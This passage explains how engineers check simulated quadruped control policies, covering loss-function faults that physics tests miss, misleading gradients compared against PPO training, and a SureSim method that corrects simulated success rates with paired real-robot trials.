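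The physics tests can't detect a poorly chosen loss function. A quadruped that somersaults without exploiting a simulator error can pass the energy check, barely penetrate the floor and behave the same way in every simulator. Someone has to watch the motion and compare it with the task, preferably from several camera angles and with commands that include standing still. Exact success criteria outside the loss help catch faults that are hard to see, such as a slow drift or a foot that never fully leaves the ground.

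A policy damaged by a misleading gradient can also pass every physics test, because a poor motion can be physically accurate. Engineers can compare a few derivatives with the effects of small changes in the commands or weights, and should also try changes large enough to make or break a contact. They can also train with PPO on the same loss. If the PPO policy scores much better, the first-order gradient may have been misleading, or it may have led to an ordinary local optimum.

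A small number of real trials can correct a policy's success rate estimated in simulation. *Physical AI* describes a method called SureSim that pairs some real trials with simulated ones under the same conditions. For example, a policy might succeed in 85% of a large set of simulated trials. If it succeeds in 90% of 40 paired trials in simulation but only 75% on the robot, the simulator overestimates success by 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70%. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval and needs 20 to 25% fewer real trials than a similarly precise estimate from hardware alone. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions tested.
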